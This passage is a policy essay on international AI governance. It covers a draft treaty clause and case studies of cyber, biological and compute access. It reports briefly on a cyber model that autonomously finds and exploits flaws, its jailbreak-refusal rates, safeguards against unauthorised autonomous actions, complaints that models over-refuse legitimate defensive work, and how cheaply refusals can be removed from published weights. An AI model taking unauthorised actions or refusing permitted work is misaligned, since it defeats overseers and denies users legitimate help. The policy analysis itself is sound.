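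Other proposals would give the job to an international laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes concentrating advanced research in one secure institution. Countries could share its economic benefits without seeing its internal research. To allow this, the laboratory could run a model on its own computers and let members send it questions, a method that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also considers. A joint laboratory would make members less dependent on a single supplier, but they would first have to agree to build it and pay for it.

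A country that wants the benefits of more powerful AI will also ask when the limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the surveyed treaties, which included the NPT, the BWC and the Paris climate agreement, specified what would end the treaty as a whole. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies might spend the period preparing to rush ahead once it ends.

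Finke and MIRI also disagree about how much notice a member should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and a member may need to respond to an outsider that is catching up. MIRI's 12-month period would give the remaining members longer to remove the chips of a member that is leaving.

### An illustrative clause

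The text below is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It combines a ban defined by purpose, a protected area of research, a duty to share, a condition of compliance and a review date.

> 1. No party shall develop, hold, transfer or use an AI system to disable essential civilian services or to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anyone who supplies a system that could give substantial help with either shall limit its users and uses to those that fit a peaceful purpose.
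> 2. Parties remain free to research, build and use AI for all other purposes, including defence against the acts in paragraph 1.
> 3. Parties in a position to do so shall give other parties fair access to AI systems, compute and training for peaceful purposes. They may choose the form of access. They shall answer each request within 60 days and give written reasons for a refusal.
> 4. A party may claim access only while it obeys paragraph 1, enforces it on companies in its territory, and lets an international agency inspect its large computing sites and its use of what it has received. The parties shall decide by a two-thirds vote whether a party has failed to meet these conditions.
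> 5. The parties shall review this clause and its technical thresholds every two years. They may change the thresholds by a two-thirds vote, and existing thresholds remain in force until changed.

Like the "types and quantities" wording in the CWC, the second sentence of paragraph 1 gives inspectors something they can check, in this case whether a supplier has checked its customers. The written reasons in paragraph 3 would provide a record, which most disputes over export licences lack.

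The review comes after only two years because thresholds go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same ability with a ninth of the computation after two years. Keeping the old thresholds until the parties agree on new ones avoids Finke's problem of a rush at a known expiry date. However, a minority of just over a third could then block a needed change.

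### A cyber model for vetted defenders

In a staged release, a developer gives a model's most powerful functions to a few trusted users first and widens access later. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

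Ordinary users were to get a version that refuses dangerous cyber requests. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, and access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that some of the safety work was meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

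OpenAI already had tiers of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI users who passed stricter checks could get more capable tools, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. That August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had complained that AI models refused legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

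A release like Astra's would satisfy paragraph 1 of the trial clause, because the supplier restricts who can use it to match a defensive purpose. Paragraph 2 protects the defenders' work. At present, OpenAI alone decides when to admit more users. Under the clause, if a Kenyan water company wanted the advanced functions, Kenya could ask the United States for access, and the United States would have to answer within 60 days.

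It is unclear whether access is "fair" when the supplier's own government is in the first group and the public does not know which other organisations are. The clause's ban on disabling civilian services also would not cover espionage. A defender looking for flaws to repair does the same work as an attacker looking for a way in, and a government tester could keep a flaw secret and use it for spying.

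OpenAI can check how customers use a model that runs on its own computers. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids vetted users from stealing data, creating malware or carrying out destructive tests. An international agency would need to see records of how customers used the model to confirm that OpenAI was enforcing those rules. It might get the records of a water company's use, but the US government would be very reluctant to show foreign inspectors what its own testers had been doing.

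### A biological design tool

Biological design tools are AI models used to design new proteins or genetic sequences. The Arc Institute in California and its partners trained one such model, Evo 2, on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and released it in 2025. Researchers have used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses may help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from its training data to make misuse harder.

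The clause is easy to apply when the purpose is known. If a vaccine institute asks to use such a tool, paragraph 2 protects its work, and countries that can help must consider the request under paragraph 3. If a laboratory uses the same tool to make a toxin for a weapon, it breaks paragraph 1.

A harder case is a laboratory that wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape existing vaccines. The answer would help it design a better vaccine, but would also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Quantity gives little guidance, since the result may be a short computer file. The clause also leaves open how much help is "substantial", so a model that slightly improves an expert's design might qualify, depending on the reading.

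A compute threshold would not settle the matter either. A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × units of data

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is more than twice MIRI's ceiling, so a similar project would need one of the draft's exceptions. Many smaller biological tools, including some that could be misused, would fall well below the ceiling. Training computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised model is, although it is a reasonable guide to a chatbot's general ability.

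The agency could inspect records of use if the supplier ran the tool on its own computers. If laboratories had their own copies, the best check would be at the companies that make DNA to order, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. Their screening might catch a known pathogen but miss a new design. Since the BWC has no inspectors, nobody would have the authority to follow up a suspicious order abroad unless the new agency were given that authority.

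### A large chip shipment

Suppose a Kenyan company orders 20,000 H100 chips for a data centre that will serve hospitals and farmers. The chips would cost about $625 million at 2025 prices. Kenya accepts inspection, and the exporting government has no evidence that the chips are meant for weapons.

The purpose is lawful, so the exporter could not refuse without giving reasons. But paragraph 3 lets it choose the form of access, so it could offer Kenya remote use of chips in another country instead of a shipment. Kenya might see this as a way to keep it dependent, and the clause does not make clear whether the substitute would be fair. MIRI's draft is more favourable to the buyer here because it presumes approval for sales between members, although the members must give 14 days' notice and the technical body must still agree.

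The chips' declared use would be weak evidence of how they were used later. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, then 20,000 working at the same efficiency need about 14 hours. A large cluster would probably be somewhat less efficient, but the company could still finish a prohibited training run and return to analysing scans between two monthly inspections.

The exporting country's licensing office would check the buyer before shipment, and agency inspectors could then count the chips by serial number. To monitor how the chips are used, Scher and colleagues propose continuous checks with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so the hospitals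 could still use AI but a large training run would be impractical. This would also prevent Kenya from training a substantial model of its own for peaceful purposes.

### Publication of model weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to the model at once, including people in countries that have accepted no limits. Paragraph 2 of the trial clause protects the publication of a small translation model, because the model offers no substantial help with an attack.

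Publishing the weights of a model with Astra's cyber abilities would break paragraph 1 even if the developer wanted only to help defenders, because the developer could not limit who used the model to defenders. The second sentence of paragraph 1 is needed to cover this case, since a ban based on intent alone would allow the release.

Most models fall between these examples. A developer may publish a model that seems harmless, and someone else may train it further until it is dangerous. The clause does not specify whether the original developer is responsible. Its condition of compliance also cannot be enforced once the weights are published, because the developer cannot take them back from a country that breaks the rules.

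MIRI's draft has the same difficulty with models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published weights, so they cap further training at 10²³ FLOP instead. That cap would prevent major improvements, but removing a model's refusals usually takes far less computation, and a user could do it on a small cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

A national institute or the agency could test a model before publication. That is the only useful time to check, although a test cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The parties would have to decide whether a developer may publish once a test finds no such ability, or must first provide further evidence that the model is safe. Requiring further evidence would protect against dangerous abilities the test missed, but it could also let a few large companies keep competitors and poorer countries from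 studying the best models.

### Objections

Sharing AI will give dangerous abilities to more people, and Dennis and colleagues warn that it may also make competition worse. A country that was far behind may decide, after receiving help, that it has a chance of winning a race it would otherwise have avoided. The nuclear evidence gives some support to this concern, since sensitive assistance appears to have helped states acquire weapons.

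The best reply is to share forms of AI that the supplier can control, and to start with uses that also protect the supplier. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the space data that the United States gives other countries, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. Cyber defence has a similar advantage, because when a Kenyan engineer reports a flaw in widely used software, its maker can fix it for American users too. The need for control also supports MIRI's stricter rule for chip-making equipment, since chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a factory can keep making them after its owner leaves the agreement.

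A supplier that can easily cut off access can also use that power to coerce the recipient. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that has planned around such access may be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it. Requiring a two-thirds vote before suspension would offer some protection, but a supplier determined to break the agreement could still switch off the service.

Poorer countries have good reason to expect that nobody will pay for promises to share AI's benefits. *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing such promises over time among the hurdles to agreements on advanced AI. *Article III*, an earlier version of part of MIRI's text, allowed members to make voluntary contributions towards beneficial uses of safe AI. The later draft requires contributions from the Executive Council's members, but these fund the coalition's regular budget, and no share is reserved for poorer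 countries.

One answer is to rely on benefits that need little public money, such as a presumption that members may buy chips. This presumption would do little for countries that cannot afford them, so the agreement would also need a compulsory fund. The parties could finance the fund with a small charge on licensed exports. A charge of 0.1 per cent on $10 billion of chips would raise $10 million, enough for training and some remote access but not for data centres. Exporters would have to accept the charge, and disputes over compulsory payments have held up the BWC's cooperation fund.

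Private ownership is a more practical difficulty, because a government that promises to share AI depends on companies that have their own customers, trade secrets and security concerns.

A government could make AI developers accept inspection by passing laws like those that CWC members passed for chemical companies, but making a company serve a particular foreign customer is harder. The government could instead buy access and pass it on, or make fair treatment of foreign applicants a condition of a licence. Either way, it could keep its promise without owning the technology, but it would need a budget or a licensing law before signing.
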